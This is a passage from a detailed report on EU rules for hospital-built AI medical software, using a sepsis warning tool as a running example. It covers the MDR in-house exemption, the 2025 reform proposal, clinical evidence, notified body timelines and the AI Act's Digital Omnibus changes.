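The MDCG allows hospitals to share a written procedure for making a device, because a procedure is not a device. Each of the five could therefore train its own model from a common procedure, with its own file, justification and declaration. That reasoning does not cover copying the trained model, which is most of the device. Hospitals may also share a tool's results if the hospital that made the tool reads them first. That could work for a second opinion on a scan, but hardly for warnings that a nurse needs within minutes.

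If the researchers start a spin-off company and the hospital transfers the software to it, the company is a separate legal entity and not a health institution, so it needs a CE mark before it can supply the tool to anyone, including the original hospital. The hospital could keep running its own version under the exemption, with its own staff maintaining it. But if the company gets the mark, its product will probably be the clearest example of an equivalent device, and the hospital will have to justify its own version again.

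According to the MDCG, a rival product that later gains a CE mark does not invalidate the hospital's original justification for its own tool, but the hospital must review that justification. If the new product is at least equivalent and meets the patients' needs at the appropriate level, the hospital should begin switching to it. The guidance sets no deadline for completing the switch.

### What the 2025 proposal would change

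The European Commission's proposal would keep the exemption's basic conditions and loosen several of them:

| Subject | In force | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Never to another legal entity | Allowed to another health institution if public health, patient safety or patient health justifies it, or for a public health emergency |
| Documentation | Facility, process, design, performance data and intended purpose | Whatever the authority needs to check the tool against Annex I |
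| Building the device as documented | Hospital must ensure it | Deleted |
| Information on request | Manufacture, modification and use | Use, with the reasons for any transfer and for not using a marketed device |
| A marketed device comes to meet the need | No time limit in the law | Hospital may continue for up to 10 years |
| Quality system, public declaration, review of experience, no industrial scale | Required | Still required |

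Under the reform, the MDR would still require hospitals to show that the market offers no equivalent device. A hospital that starts building a sepsis tool when an equivalent one is already on sale would therefore fall outside the exemption. The reform would remove this condition only in the separate regulation on in vitro diagnostics, a limit that accounts of it commonly leave out. Comparisons written for laboratories, such as LabMed's, set out the diagnostics version of Article 5(5), which a reader could easily mistake for the rule on all devices.

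The 10 years would begin when the hospital "becomes aware" that a marketed device can meet its patients' needs. If such a device appeared in June 2028 and the hospital noticed at once, it could use its own tool until June 2038. This would give hospitals the certainty that the current guidance lacks, but those that checked the market less closely could use their own tools for longer. The MDCG's non-binding advice to keep watching the market would therefore matter more than it does now.

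The consortium would benefit most. One hospital could pass its model to the other four if it could justify the transfer. All five would have to track where the model went, and the receiving hospitals would have to report incidents to the hospital that built it. The draft doesn't specify who is responsible if a receiving hospital retrains the model on its own patients' data, which hospitals would often want to do.

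*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) expects the proposed changes to encourage hospitals to develop and share their own tools, but identifies three problems with applying the changes to software. First, "patient health" hardly limits transfers, because every medical device is meant to serve it, and a hospital can make its software differ from a marketed product by adding a feature. Second, hospitals could use AI for years without the outside checks that commercial products undergo. Third, a company could supply software that reaches patients under a hospital's responsibility and quality system, without ever certifying it.

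One author works for Philips, which competes with hospital-built software, but the third problem is real regardless. The ban on industrial-scale production would still apply, but that limit is vague for a product that costs almost nothing to copy. Freyer and colleagues want the law to require hospitals to have substantive control of their in-house devices, which would address the problem more directly.

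The BioMed Alliance (2026), which represents European medical societies, wants less administrative work for health institutions and safe sharing between them. But MedTech Denmark, an industry association, is "deeply concerned" about giving hospitals more power to develop their own devices.

According to Freyer and colleagues, Parliament's draft report went further than the Commission and would have applied Annex I to in-house devices "proportionately" and dropped the public declaration. It is unclear whether the version the public health committee later approved kept either change. Dropping the declaration would be a mistake for AI, because without a notified body or a certificate, the declaration is the only document from which outsiders can learn that the tool exists. Freyer and colleagues think the whole reform will probably become law in 2027 or 2028, so a hospital planning for next year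 should work from the current conditions.

### Whether the sepsis tool qualifies

The sepsis tool does not qualify today because the hospital has no evidence yet of how it performs on a working ward and hasn't shown that there is no equivalent on the market.

The study could supply the evidence about performance. It will be harder to justify using the hospital's own tool instead of a marketed product. Adults on a general ward are not an unusual patient group, and a market search will probably turn up CE-marked sepsis software intended for them. The hospital would then have to show that its own tool performs better. It could run the marketed products and its own tool on the same stored records, set to raise the same number of false alarms, and compare how many cases each one finds and how early. If its own tool finds clearly more cases, or finds them hours sooner, the hospital has a good justification.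 If the results are about the same, it should buy the commercial product.

The hospital can meet the remaining conditions. It runs the tool only on its own ward screens, and much of the documentation will already exist because the study application required it. The hospital would mainly need to add a quality system, the public declaration and a routine for reviewing errors.

Even then, the hospital should expect to switch the warnings off for a while after the study, because it can't sign the declaration until it has analysed the results. Managers should tell the nurses about this gap before the study starts.

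The exemption would also cover only the hospital's own wards. The team in this example wants other hospitals to use the tool, so it still needs a CE mark, and the exemption would at best let the hospital keep using the tool in the meantime. The team should therefore keep to its plan for an Article 62 study, because the results can support both the in-house file and the application for a certificate.

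## From study results to a CE mark

Once the sepsis study ends, the hospital has to turn its results into evidence that a notified body will accept. Article 61 of the MDR requires the maker to specify how much clinical evidence its device needs and to justify that level based on the device's characteristics and intended purpose. The MDR sets no minimum number of patients or level of accuracy, so the maker and the notified body have to decide how much evidence is enough for each product.

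### The three parts of clinical evaluation

Most of them work from MDCG's *Guidance on Clinical Evaluation (MDR) / Performance Evaluation (IVDR) of Medical Device Software* (2020), known as MDCG 2020-1. It divides the evidence for software into three parts.

**Valid clinical association** means that the software's output is linked to the condition it is meant to reveal. For the sepsis tool, the team would cite medical guidelines and published studies showing that fast breathing, low blood pressure and certain laboratory results accompany sepsis. If the literature doesn't support a link, the maker has to produce new data. The guidance gives the example of an app that measures sleep quality and also predicts whether a breathing machine will help a patient with sleep apnoea. Researchers have established how to measure sleep quality, but not that it predicts whether the treatment will work, so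 the maker has to test that claim.

**Technical performance** is the software's ability to turn input data into the intended output accurately and reliably. The sepsis team would show that the tool calculates the right score from a given set of readings, handles late or missing values and resists unauthorised access. It would also have to show that the model works on the whole intended population, not only on patients like those it was trained on. Much of this evidence already exists, because the team needed it to start the study.

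**Clinical performance** is the software's ability to produce output that is useful for its intended purpose when the intended users apply it to the intended patients. The usual measures include sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the software flags, and specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag.

The maker doesn't have to complete the parts in order, but it needs evidence for each claimed benefit and each use. If the hospital wants its label to cover surgical wards, results from medical wards alone probably won't be enough.

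### What the sepsis tool's results would mean

Suppose the study finds a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and 2% of ward patients develop sepsis. For 10,000 patients, the results would be:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| No warning | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The tool raises 160 true alarms and 980 false ones, so only 14% of the patients it flags have sepsis. It classifies 8,980 of the 10,000 patients correctly, an accuracy of 89.8%, but software that never raised an alarm would be 98% accurate.

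The ratio of false to true alarms depends heavily on how common sepsis is. If the team tested the same tool on 10,000 stored records, chosen so that half the patients had sepsis, it would count 4,000 true alarms and only 500 false ones. Sensitivity and specificity would be the same as on the ward, but the tool would look far less disruptive. A notified body should therefore ask how the maker selected its test data.

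The team could reduce false alarms by raising the warning threshold. If that lowered sensitivity to 65% and raised specificity to 96%, the tool would give 392 false alarms and 130 true ones, or about three to one. But it would miss 70 patients with sepsis instead of 40.

None of these figures shows that patients benefit. Suppose doctors had already started treating 100 of the 160 correctly flagged patients before the warning appeared. Staff would then have learned something new about only 60 patients, and there would have been about 16 false alarms for each of those 60. If a nurse spends 10 minutes on each false alarm, they take 163 hours in total. Whether the 60 patients receive antibiotics sooner depends on how the staff respond.

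Using the tool on a ward also makes its accuracy harder to measure. A warning might lead to antibiotics so early that the patient never meets the definition of sepsis, and the analysis would then count a successful warning as a false alarm. The team can use wards without the tool as a comparison.

The MDR does not always require proof that a device improves health. Its definition of clinical benefit also includes better patient management and outcomes related to diagnosis. The MDCG accepts that the benefit of software may lie in accurate information, because the patient's final outcome also depends on later tests and treatment. How much the hospital has to prove therefore depends on what it claims. If it claims that the tool identifies patients who need prompt assessment, it has to show that the tool has good accuracy and that nurses can use the warnings. A claim that patients get antibiotics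 sooner because of the tool requires a comparison with wards that don't have it.

A claim that the tool saves lives would be much harder to prove. Suppose 20% of patients with sepsis die and the tool could reduce this to 18%. With the usual statistical settings (80% power and a 5% significance level), a trial would need about 12,000 patients with sepsis. If 2% of patients have sepsis, the hospital would have to include 600,000 patients, and more if it randomised whole wards.

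### When a clinical investigation is compulsory

Article 61(4) requires a clinical investigation for implantable and class III devices, with some exceptions. A maker can avoid a new investigation if it has modified its own marketed device and can show that the two versions are equivalent. It can also rely on another company's equivalent device, but only with a contract that gives it full and continuing access to that device's technical documentation. Certain devices that were lawful under the old directives are also exempt. If the sepsis tool were class III, the hospital would have to run an investigation, because it has no earlier product and a competitor has little reason to share its documentation.

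In class IIb it would not be automatic, but the MDCG says software may need a prospective study, which follows patients forward in time, if it predicts a patient's future state or affects decisions about care. The sepsis tool does both, so the hospital should expect a notified body to ask for such a study whichever class applies.

For other software, the group accepts that a retrospective analysis may be more appropriate if the maker has enough good data from the intended population. One of its examples is software that finds aneurysms (dangerous bulges in the aorta), spinal fractures and liver cysts on CT scans. The group suggests that usability tests, together with the evidence on clinical association and technical performance, could be sufficient for this software, and that the maker can add a retrospective analysis if it has the data. This seems lenient, since a missed aneurysm can kill.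 The group also warns that following its examples doesn't guarantee that a real product will be accepted.

For devices outside the compulsory group, Article 61(10) lets the maker rely on non-clinical tests alone if clinical data are not an appropriate way to show that the device meets the requirements. The maker must justify this from its risk analysis and still write a clinical evaluation.

These rules explain why companies can certify much medical AI on retrospective data. Most medical AI is below class III, and much of it analyses images that hospitals already store. A company can run its software on thousands of old scans without asking any patients for consent. For a rare disease, an archive may also contain more cases than a prospective study could collect in years.

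The guidance asks makers to meet the formal requirements of the MDR's articles on clinical investigations "as far as appropriate", even for retrospective studies done before certification. The group's later guidance, described in section 4, treats such studies as outside those articles. The later position is more specific, but a team should still keep its ethics and data protection approvals in the file, because an assessor may ask whether the team obtained the data lawfully.

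### The published evidence behind CE-marked AI

A hospital that buys medical AI usually can't read the clinical evaluation behind the CE mark, so it depends on what companies and researchers publish. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2021) found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of 100 CE-marked AI products for radiology.

Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, repeated the count with 173 products from 90 companies and papers published up to March 2023:

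| | 2020 count | 2023 count |
|---|---|---|
| Products with at least one peer-reviewed paper | 36% | 66% |
| Products with evidence beyond feasibility and accuracy | 18% | 31% |
| Papers using data from several centres | 30% | 41% |
| Papers independent of the company | 49% | 45% |
| Papers with a prospective design | 19% | 16% |

The last three rows compare the 237 papers in the original count with 421 papers added later. The small falls in independent and prospective studies could be due to chance, but there was clearly no improvement. "Evidence beyond feasibility and accuracy" is a broad category that includes studies of whether radiologists read scans better with the software, as well as studies of treatment, patient outcomes and costs.

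Among the 85 products in both counts, the share with a peer-reviewed paper rose from 39% in the first to 81% in the second, which left about a fifth without one. The rise suggests that many companies publish after they start selling.

These figures don't measure the evidence notified bodies saw, because a company can submit data it never publishes. They also provide little information about the MDR itself. The number of new products peaked at 44 in 2020, before the MDR applied, and fell to 4 in 2022. Antonissen and colleagues attribute the fall to a saturated market and the stricter rules. The count also ended before the results of the Swedish MASAI trial were published.

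Narrower surveys found similar gaps. *The scientific evidence of commercial AI products for MRI acceleration* (2025) looked at software that shortens MRI scans and found that only four articles (19%) prospectively tested its effect on diagnostic performance. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* examined 14 certified class IIb products. One looks for 124 findings on chest X-rays, and the survey lists three publications for it. Since a maker needs evidence for each use, most of the evidence for those 124 findings must be in files that buyers can't see.

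### CORE-MD's score for matching evidence to risk

CORE-MD, an EU-funded project on how to test high-risk devices, proposed a way to decide which AI tools need extensive clinical evidence before approval and which can collect more of it afterwards. Rademakers, Biasin and colleagues (2025), in *CORE-MD clinical risk score for regulatory evaluation of artificial intelligence-based medical device*, give each tool between 4 and 12 points:

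| | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between output and condition | Strong, with easy human oversight | Moderate, with difficult oversight | Weak, with no possible oversight |
| Testing | Broad external data | Narrow external data | Internal data only |
| Patient's situation | Non-serious | Serious | Critical |
| Function of the output | Informs | Drives | Diagnoses or treats |

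A tool needs extensive evaluation before approval if the points for the patient's situation and the output's function total 5 or more, or if those points plus the points for testing total 6 or more. "Broad external data" means data from centres, equipment, periods and patient groups other than those used to train the model.

Under this scheme, the sepsis tool scores 3 for a critical situation and 2 for driving care, so it reaches 5 and needs extensive evaluation. If the hospital could show that the tool only informs staff, the subtotal would fall to 4. The tool would still need broad external testing to avoid extensive evaluation, because a model tested only on the hospital's own data would reach 7.

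Rademakers and colleagues do not treat a tool as low-risk merely because a person will check its output. They argue that the checker's expertise is unknown and that there is still no reliable way to stop people from trusting software too readily. COCIR takes nearly the opposite position and proposes lowering the risk class when a professional oversees the software. Ease of oversight affects a tool's total score, but neither of the two thresholds.

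In a structured consultation, 80% of the experts supported a scoring system, and 88% agreed that low-risk tools with a clear benefit could go on sale with less evidence if follow-up was a formal requirement. Only 33 experts took part in the first round and 26 in the second. The score has no official status, does not cover large language models, and relies on the same disputed distinction between informing and driving care as Rule 11's guidance. Rademakers and colleagues themselves want researchers to test whether it works across different products. The score's main advantage for a developer is showing early on when data from one hospital will look insufficient.

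### The notified body's check

The hospital needs a certificate from a notified body in either of the classes its software might fall into. The notified body audits the quality management system, which must now meet the full requirements for commercial manufacturers, not just the lighter ones for in-house devices. It also examines the technical documentation, including the clinical evaluation, for every class III device and for a sample of class IIa and IIb devices. The sample is drawn from each category of device in class IIa and from each narrower group of similar devices in class IIb. Because the hospital has only one product, the notified body will examine that product's documentation in either class.

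The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) gives durations up to February 2026. Of the 52 notified bodies designated under the MDR, 47 had issued a new certificate for a quality system alone, and 39 had issued one for a quality system and a product together. The table shows the share of those 47 and 39 that gave each duration, counted from the signing of the contract to the new certificate:

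| Time to certificate | Quality system only (as for class IIb software) | Quality system and product (as for class III) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 2% | 0% |
| 6–12 months | 30% | 8% |
| 13–18 months | 62% | 51% |
| 19–24 months | 2% | 31% |
| Over 24 months | 4% | 10% |

The figures cover all kinds of device, so AI software may take more or less time. The first step, signing the contract, took less than two months in 65% of cases.

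Some of the delay comes from the makers. Only 14 of the 52 notified bodies considered more than half of the files they received complete. The notified bodies had refused 989 of 31,902 applications, most often because the device was outside the body's designation or the application was incomplete. The hospital should check that a notified body is designated for its type of software before spending months on that body's forms.

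New time limits will apply to contracts signed from 25 February 2027. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) gives a notified body 30 days to review a complete application and sign the contract, 120 days for the quality system audit, 90 days for the product review and 20 days for the decision. The audit and product review normally run in parallel, so the total is 170 days. The notified body can stop the clock up to four times during the audit and up to four times during the product review while it waits for the maker's answers.

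If the hospital submitted a complete application on 1 February 2028, it could have its certificate around 20 July. Four 30-day pauses during the audit would move that date to mid-November. The durations in the survey include the time makers spent answering questions, so they are not directly comparable with the new limits. A hospital that answers slowly could still wait more than a year. Missing a deadline neither entitles the maker to a certificate nor allows the notified body to refuse one.

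Fees are harder to plan for. Notified bodies set their own and must publish lists of standard fees, but a hospital can't tell from an hourly rate how many hours the assessment will take. The European Commission found that quotations varied too much for makers to estimate the total reliably. Under the new rules, a quotation must break down the expected costs, including typical surveillance costs, and the notified body must give advance warning and reasons if the estimate rises by more than 10%. From 2028, each notified body must also publish a yearly report with the median total cost of its completed assessments. Until then, the hospital's best option is to ask several notified bodies for quotations before applying to one.

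The 2025 proposal would require notified bodies to charge small companies less and would let the Commission set fee levels. A university hospital is too large to qualify for the lower fees, but a spin-off might.

After the notified body issues the certificate, the hospital signs the declaration of conformity, registers the tool and adds the CE mark with the notified body's identification number. It can then supply the tool to other hospitals, but it must keep updating the clinical evaluation with data from everyday use.

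### When the model changes after approval

The certificate is based on evidence about the model that the notified body assessed, and a retrained model can miss patients whom the old one would have caught. Leaving the model unchanged is also risky, because it can become less accurate as the hospital's equipment and patients change.

For class III devices, the maker needs the notified body's approval for changes that could affect safety or performance. For class IIb devices, the certificate covers the quality system, and the formal duty concerns substantial changes to that system or to the range of devices, so whether retraining needs prior review depends more on the procedures agreed with the notified body. In both classes, the MDCG expects makers to consider revalidating clinical performance for every new release, and to record their reasons if they don't.

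Under the new time limits, a notified body can take 30 days to review a proposed change, 90 more for any further assessment and 20 to update the certificate. That is up to 140 days, not counting pauses, for a model that the team might want to retrain every few months.

The European Commission's 2025 proposal would require notified bodies to distinguish between changes a maker can introduce without telling them, changes it only has to report, and changes that need approval. Where appropriate, the maker and the notified body would also agree on a **predetermined change control plan**. In the plan, the maker would describe certain future changes and how it will test them, and could then introduce them without a new approval each time.

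For the sepsis tool, such a plan might allow the hospital to retrain the model on new patients twice a year without changing its inputs or intended purpose. The hospital could release a new version only if that version detected at least 80% of sepsis cases in a separate set of recent records, raised no more than 6.5 false alarms per true alarm, and did no worse than the old version in patients over 75. Adding a new kind of input or extending the tool to children would still need approval.

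A plan like this depends on the quality of its tests. If the team reuses the same test records, it will gradually choose models that suit those records, and the records will become outdated. New records have a different problem, because the tool's warnings have already influenced how doctors diagnosed and treated those patients. Rademakers and colleagues also consider such plans difficult for AI, because the patients and the way people use the software can change after release. The notified body would therefore need to examine how the hospital refreshes its test data as closely as it examines the model.

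### A wider definition of clinical data

Under the current definition, clinical data on a manufacturer's own device come mainly from clinical investigations, peer-reviewed reports of clinical experience and monitoring after sale. A retrospective test by the manufacturer does not fit easily into these categories, since it is usually not a clinical investigation. The guidance still lists retrospective studies among acceptable sources.

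The 2025 proposal would add "other studies published in scientific literature" on the device itself. The European Commission says these studies would not need peer review. The sepsis team's test on stored records would then clearly count once it was published. The draft definition doesn't specify whether posting a manuscript online counts as publication in scientific literature. This could matter a great deal for AI, where researchers often post papers before review.

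Two related changes may have a larger effect. The proposal would let makers rely on non-clinical data alone in more cases, and the Commission considers such data sufficient for many devices that are not high-risk. The proposal would also remove the need for a contract with the maker of an equivalent device. A company could then base its case on a rival's published trial without seeing how the rival built its product. That is reasonable for two bandages made of the same material, but two sepsis models with the same inputs and overall accuracy can miss different patients because their makers trained them on different data.

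The Commission argues for these changes on the grounds that clinical data are slow and expensive to produce. Rademakers and colleagues add that excessive demands can keep useful low-risk tools from patients, and they would accept less evidence before sale in exchange for more afterwards. The radiology surveys give this some support, since many products gained published evidence over time.

But that exchange works only if someone insists on the later evidence, and the proposal would also reduce checks after sale. Makers would update their safety reports less often. Notified bodies could carry out surveillance audits every two years if there were no safety issues, and they would re-examine the technical documentation for most class IIa and IIb devices only when monitoring data raised concerns. Nurses may report annoying false alarms, but monitoring is less likely to reveal the sepsis tool's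 most serious error, a missed case, because the patient's decline can look like the ordinary course of the disease.

Antonissen and colleagues cite earlier researchers in warning that approval does not guarantee clinical effectiveness, especially when validation relies heavily on retrospective studies. Published evidence on how AI affects patients was already scarce under rules that the Commission considers too strict. Starting with less evidence is a reasonable risk for the migraine app, because a wrong forecast does little harm. But the hospital needs to compare software that changes how ward staff look for sepsis with ordinary care before other hospitals rely on it, even if a future law lets the hospital submit less evidence.

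## What the EU AI Act adds for medical software under test

Medical software that uses AI must comply with the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, as well as with the MDR. The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026 and postponed most of those duties for medical devices to 2 August 2028. The sepsis study will be over by then, but the hospital may still be waiting for its CE mark.

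The Act covers only software that infers from its inputs how to generate an output. A neural network that warns of sepsis does this, but a spreadsheet that adds up points chosen by doctors probably doesn't.

### How the MDR class decides AI Act status

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, medical software is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and the device needs a third-party assessment, which under the MDR means assessment by a notified body. MDCG 2025-6 (MDCG, 2025), a set of non-binding answers also endorsed by the member states' Artificial Intelligence Board, applies this test to each device class. AI software in class IIa, IIb or III is high-risk, but ordinary class I software is not, because its maker assesses it without a notified body.

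A device's AI Act status depends on its MDR class and does not affect that class. The sepsis tool is therefore high-risk whether it belongs in class IIb or class III. The migraine app in section 3 is high-risk today because it is in class IIa. If the proposed change to Rule 11 moved it to class I, its maker would no longer need a notified body or have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

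The Omnibus narrowed the definition of "safety component". AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health. This could help the maker of an infusion pump whose AI only rearranges the menu for each nurse. It makes no difference to the sepsis tool, because that tool is itself the device.

According to the MDCG, a tool that a hospital builds for its own patients is not high-risk under Article 6(1) if it meets the conditions of the in-house exemption. No notified body assesses such a tool, so it does not meet the article's second condition for high-risk status. The Act's bans on certain practices still apply, and the MDCG has promised further guidance because in-house AI can also be risky.

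That answer may be incomplete, because Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses that are high-risk in their own right, including emergency patient triage. A hospital that builds its own software to rank patients in the emergency department could therefore have a high-risk system even if no notified body is involved. The triage entry is less likely to apply to the sepsis tool, which watches patients already on a ward.

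### What the high-risk requirements add

Much of what the Act requires of high-risk systems overlaps with the file the sepsis team already needs under the Medical Device Regulation. The hospital can keep one technical file and one quality system for both laws, and the MDCG strongly encourages manufacturers to do so.

The Act mainly adds requirements for the model and its data. The team must check that the training data represent the patients on the wards and look for biases that could harm particular groups. The tool must automatically log its operation throughout its life, and staff must be able to understand and override its output. Risk management must also cover fundamental rights, such as protection from discrimination.

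After the tool goes on sale, the hospital must also monitor how it interacts with other AI systems, where relevant. For example, if the laboratory buys software that reorders its queue of blood tests, the sepsis tool might receive some results later and miss cases it used to catch, even though nobody had changed the tool.

### Where the research exclusions end

The AI Act does not apply to most early research, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Article 2(6) excludes AI developed and put into service only for scientific research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before an AI system goes on the market or into service, but not "testing in real world conditions".

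The sepsis team can't rely on Article 2(6) because it is building its tool for patient care. A laboratory could rely on it for a model used only to study which blood values change first in sepsis.

The exclusion in Article 2(8) covers the team's tests on stored records and in its simulated ward, but it no longer applies once nurses on a real ward see the warnings. It probably doesn't cover a silent test either, because the software runs on a working ward with current patients, even though nobody acts on its output. A silent test could therefore count as real-world testing under the AI Act even in a country that doesn't treat it as a clinical investigation under the MDR.

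Device makers worry that a clinical study might count as placing the product on the market, which would mean meeting the high-risk requirements before they had finished collecting evidence. According to Sidley's *EU Digital Omnibus*, the Commission has made guidance on the research exclusion a priority, partly because of this concern. In its *Digital Omnibus Consultation* (2026), the European industry association MedTech Europe asked lawmakers to state explicitly that investigational devices are neither on the market nor in service. The MDR's definitions already exclude these devices from both categories, but the Omnibus did not add such an exclusion to the AI Act.

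Under Article 3(57) of the AI Act, real-world testing does not count as placing a system on the market or putting it into service if the test meets the conditions of Article 57, on regulatory sandboxes, or Article 60, on testing outside them.

### Whether a clinical investigation must also follow Article 60

Until July 2026, Article 60 of the AI Act covered only the uses listed in Annex III. The Omnibus extended it to products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, which include the MDR. A maker may now test such a product in real-world conditions at any time before it goes on the market, if the test meets the article's requirements.

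Article 60 also leaves other EU and national law on testing these products unaffected. The MDCG relied on this provision in June 2025, before the extension, when it treated a clinical investigation as real-world testing that the AI Act permits if the sponsor follows the MDR.

Since the extension, the clause can support two readings. On the first, the MDR alone governs clinical investigations, and Article 60 is for tests that the MDR doesn't cover. On the second, the sponsor must comply with both. The second reading would cause practical problems:

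| | MDR, class IIb study under Article 62 | Article 60 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| When the test can start | After validation, unless national law requires more | After approval, or after 30 days without an answer if national law allows tacit approval |
| Maximum length | None | Six months, plus six more if the provider notifies the authority and explains why |
| If a patient withdraws | Sponsor may keep using data it has already collected | Patient may request immediate and permanent deletion of personal data |
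| Effect of the tool's output | Sponsor must control the risks | Staff must be able to reverse or disregard it |

The deletion rule would be the hardest to reconcile with a clinical study. If patients who had a bad experience withdrew and had their data erased, the tool would look safer than it was.

The first reading is more sensible, because the MDR already protects participants in detail and a second approval would add little. But the second reading has support in the AI Act's text. Article 2(8) keeps real-world testing within the Act, and Article 3(57) exempts a test from the market rules only if it meets the conditions of Article 57 or 60. MedTech Europe warned in March 2026 that extending Article 60 without aligning it with the MDR could make sponsors follow both sets of rules.

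The hospital doesn't have to settle this for its 2027 study. Article 60 concerns high-risk systems, and Article 6(1), which makes medical devices high-risk, does not apply until 2 August 2028. The MDCG used the same reasoning when the date was still 2 August 2027. A sponsor whose study will run past 2 August 2028 should ask the competent authority in writing whether it expects a separate testing plan under Article 60.

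The Act's AI literacy duty already applies. The Omnibus softened it: organisations must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level. The hospital's planned training for nurses should be enough if it explains what the tool can miss.

### The 2028 deadline and the sepsis tool

Under the Omnibus, the high-risk requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to medical devices and other products under Annex I. For devices, this is a year later than planned. Lawmakers agreed to the delay because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

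In the example in section 8, the hospital applies to a notified body on 1 February 2028 and could have its certificate around 20 July, 13 days before the 2 August deadline. One 30-day pause for questions would delay the certificate past that deadline.

This matters because, under Article 111, a system already on the market or in service on 2 August 2028 has to meet the Act's high-risk requirements only once its design changes significantly. According to the recitals, a model qualifies once its first unit does. If one ward is lawfully using the certified tool by the deadline, the hospital can go on supplying the same version to others. The MDCG's 2025 answer, which counted each unit separately, is therefore out of date.

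The hospital has little reason to rush to meet the deadline, because the advantage of meeting it may not last. The hospital plans to retrain the model, and a retrained version could count as a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, and these may include a tool meant for public hospitals.

The hospital should also ask its notified body about the body's status under the AI Act. The Omnibus lets bodies designated under the MDR assess high-risk AI for the time being, if their existing designation shows that they meet certain requirements on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, four days before the hospital's planned application. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, warns in its statement *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline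 rules* that these bodies may have to go through a completely new designation.

### Reducing the overlap between the two laws

Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the MDR procedure, so a maker does not need two separate assessments. The MDCG adds that the usual sampling of technical files for class IIa and IIb devices still applies.

The Omnibus also gives the Commission power to remove duplication between the AI Act and product laws such as the MDR. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where makers can skip or reduce an AI Act requirement because the product law already gives equal or better protection. Risk management is a likely candidate, since device makers already follow ISO 14971. The Commission can't use this power to lower overall protection, and Parliament or the Council can block its decisions. The Commission must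 also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining the two laws' procedures.

The AI Act may make retraining easier. A "substantial modification" to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, but changes that the maker planned in advance and the notified body reviewed in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The MDCG says such changes should not count as changes to the certified device under the MDR either. The sepsis team could therefore have a legal basis for its retraining plan even if the 2025 proposal fails. But the MDCG was addressing systems that keep learning after sale, so the team should ask its notified body whether retraining twice a year qualifies.

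MedTech Europe objects that the AI Act's term "substantial modification" doesn't match the terms device makers use for changes under the MDR. An update could need review under one law but not the other.

### The dispute over Section A and Section B

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The MDR is in Section A, which means the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under it. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving the MDR and the regulation on laboratory tests to Section B. Almost none of the Act applies directly to high-risk products under Section B, and the product law itself is meant to impose the AI requirements on makers.

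| | Section A, as now | Section B, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Test for high-risk status | Article 6(1) | Article 6(1) |
| Requirements on data, logs and oversight | Apply directly from 2 August 2028 | Apply only once EU device law includes them |
| Real-world testing under the AI Act | Article 60 | Article 60a, if the member state adopts a framework |
| AI Act sandboxes | Open to devices | Open only so far as device law includes the AI requirements |

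Read literally, Article 2(2) would exempt high-risk devices under Section B even from the Act's bans and from its duty to tell people they are dealing with AI. Class I software isn't high-risk, so those rules would still apply to it. Oddly, a simple wellness app in class I could then have a disclosure duty that a class III diagnostic tool didn't.

Lawmakers have already argued over this question. In March 2026 Parliament voted for amendments that included a shift from Section A to Section B, according to *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*, a summary by the Portuguese innovation institute IPN. Talks with the Council failed on 28 April, and Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the delay to disagreement over Annex I. The deal that followed on 7 May moved only machinery. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe attributes the exemption for industrial AI to sustained pressure from Germany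 and regrets that medical devices were not exempted too. Parliament approved the text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. In *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, Taylor Wessing expects the revision of the MDR to become the main place to settle the matter.

MedTech Europe argues that Section B would give makers one set of procedures and spare notified bodies a second designation while AI specialists are scarce. Most of the Act's requirements would then apply to makers only if the EU wrote them into device law, so MedTech Europe overstates its case when it says that devices would remain fully subject to them.

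Opponents of the move, including some members of Parliament, object to the discretion it would give the Commission. Parliament and the Council have already fixed the requirements and the date under Section A, whereas under Section B the Commission would choose which requirements to carry over into device law and when.

Team-NB thinks the choice makes no difference to what developers must do, because the requirements would simply move into the MDR's general safety and performance requirements. This is true only if all of them move. For machinery, lawmakers ensured this by requiring the Commission to write the AI requirements into the machinery law and apply them by 2 August 2028. The Commission's summary of the device proposal mentions no such deadline. Adding one would answer most of the objection and still give MedTech Europe the single procedure it wants.

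Until then, the sepsis team doesn't know which law will contain its AI requirements. It should still start on the training data and the logs, because both are hard to reconstruct later and either law would probably require them.

Moving the MDR to Section B could also affect people in studies. Article 60a would let a member state allow real-world testing of Section B products to check whether they meet the AI requirements. The testing framework would have to include consent and respect any legally required ethics review, but it would not have to include Article 60's condition that staff can reverse or disregard the output. Tests would have to follow the product law, except that its requirements "shall not affect" Article 60a to the extent needed to make the test possible. A developer might use that exception to argue that an MDR condition should not apply. If lawmakers move the MDR to Section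 B, they should rule out that argument for clinical investigations.

### What a regulatory sandbox would and would not change

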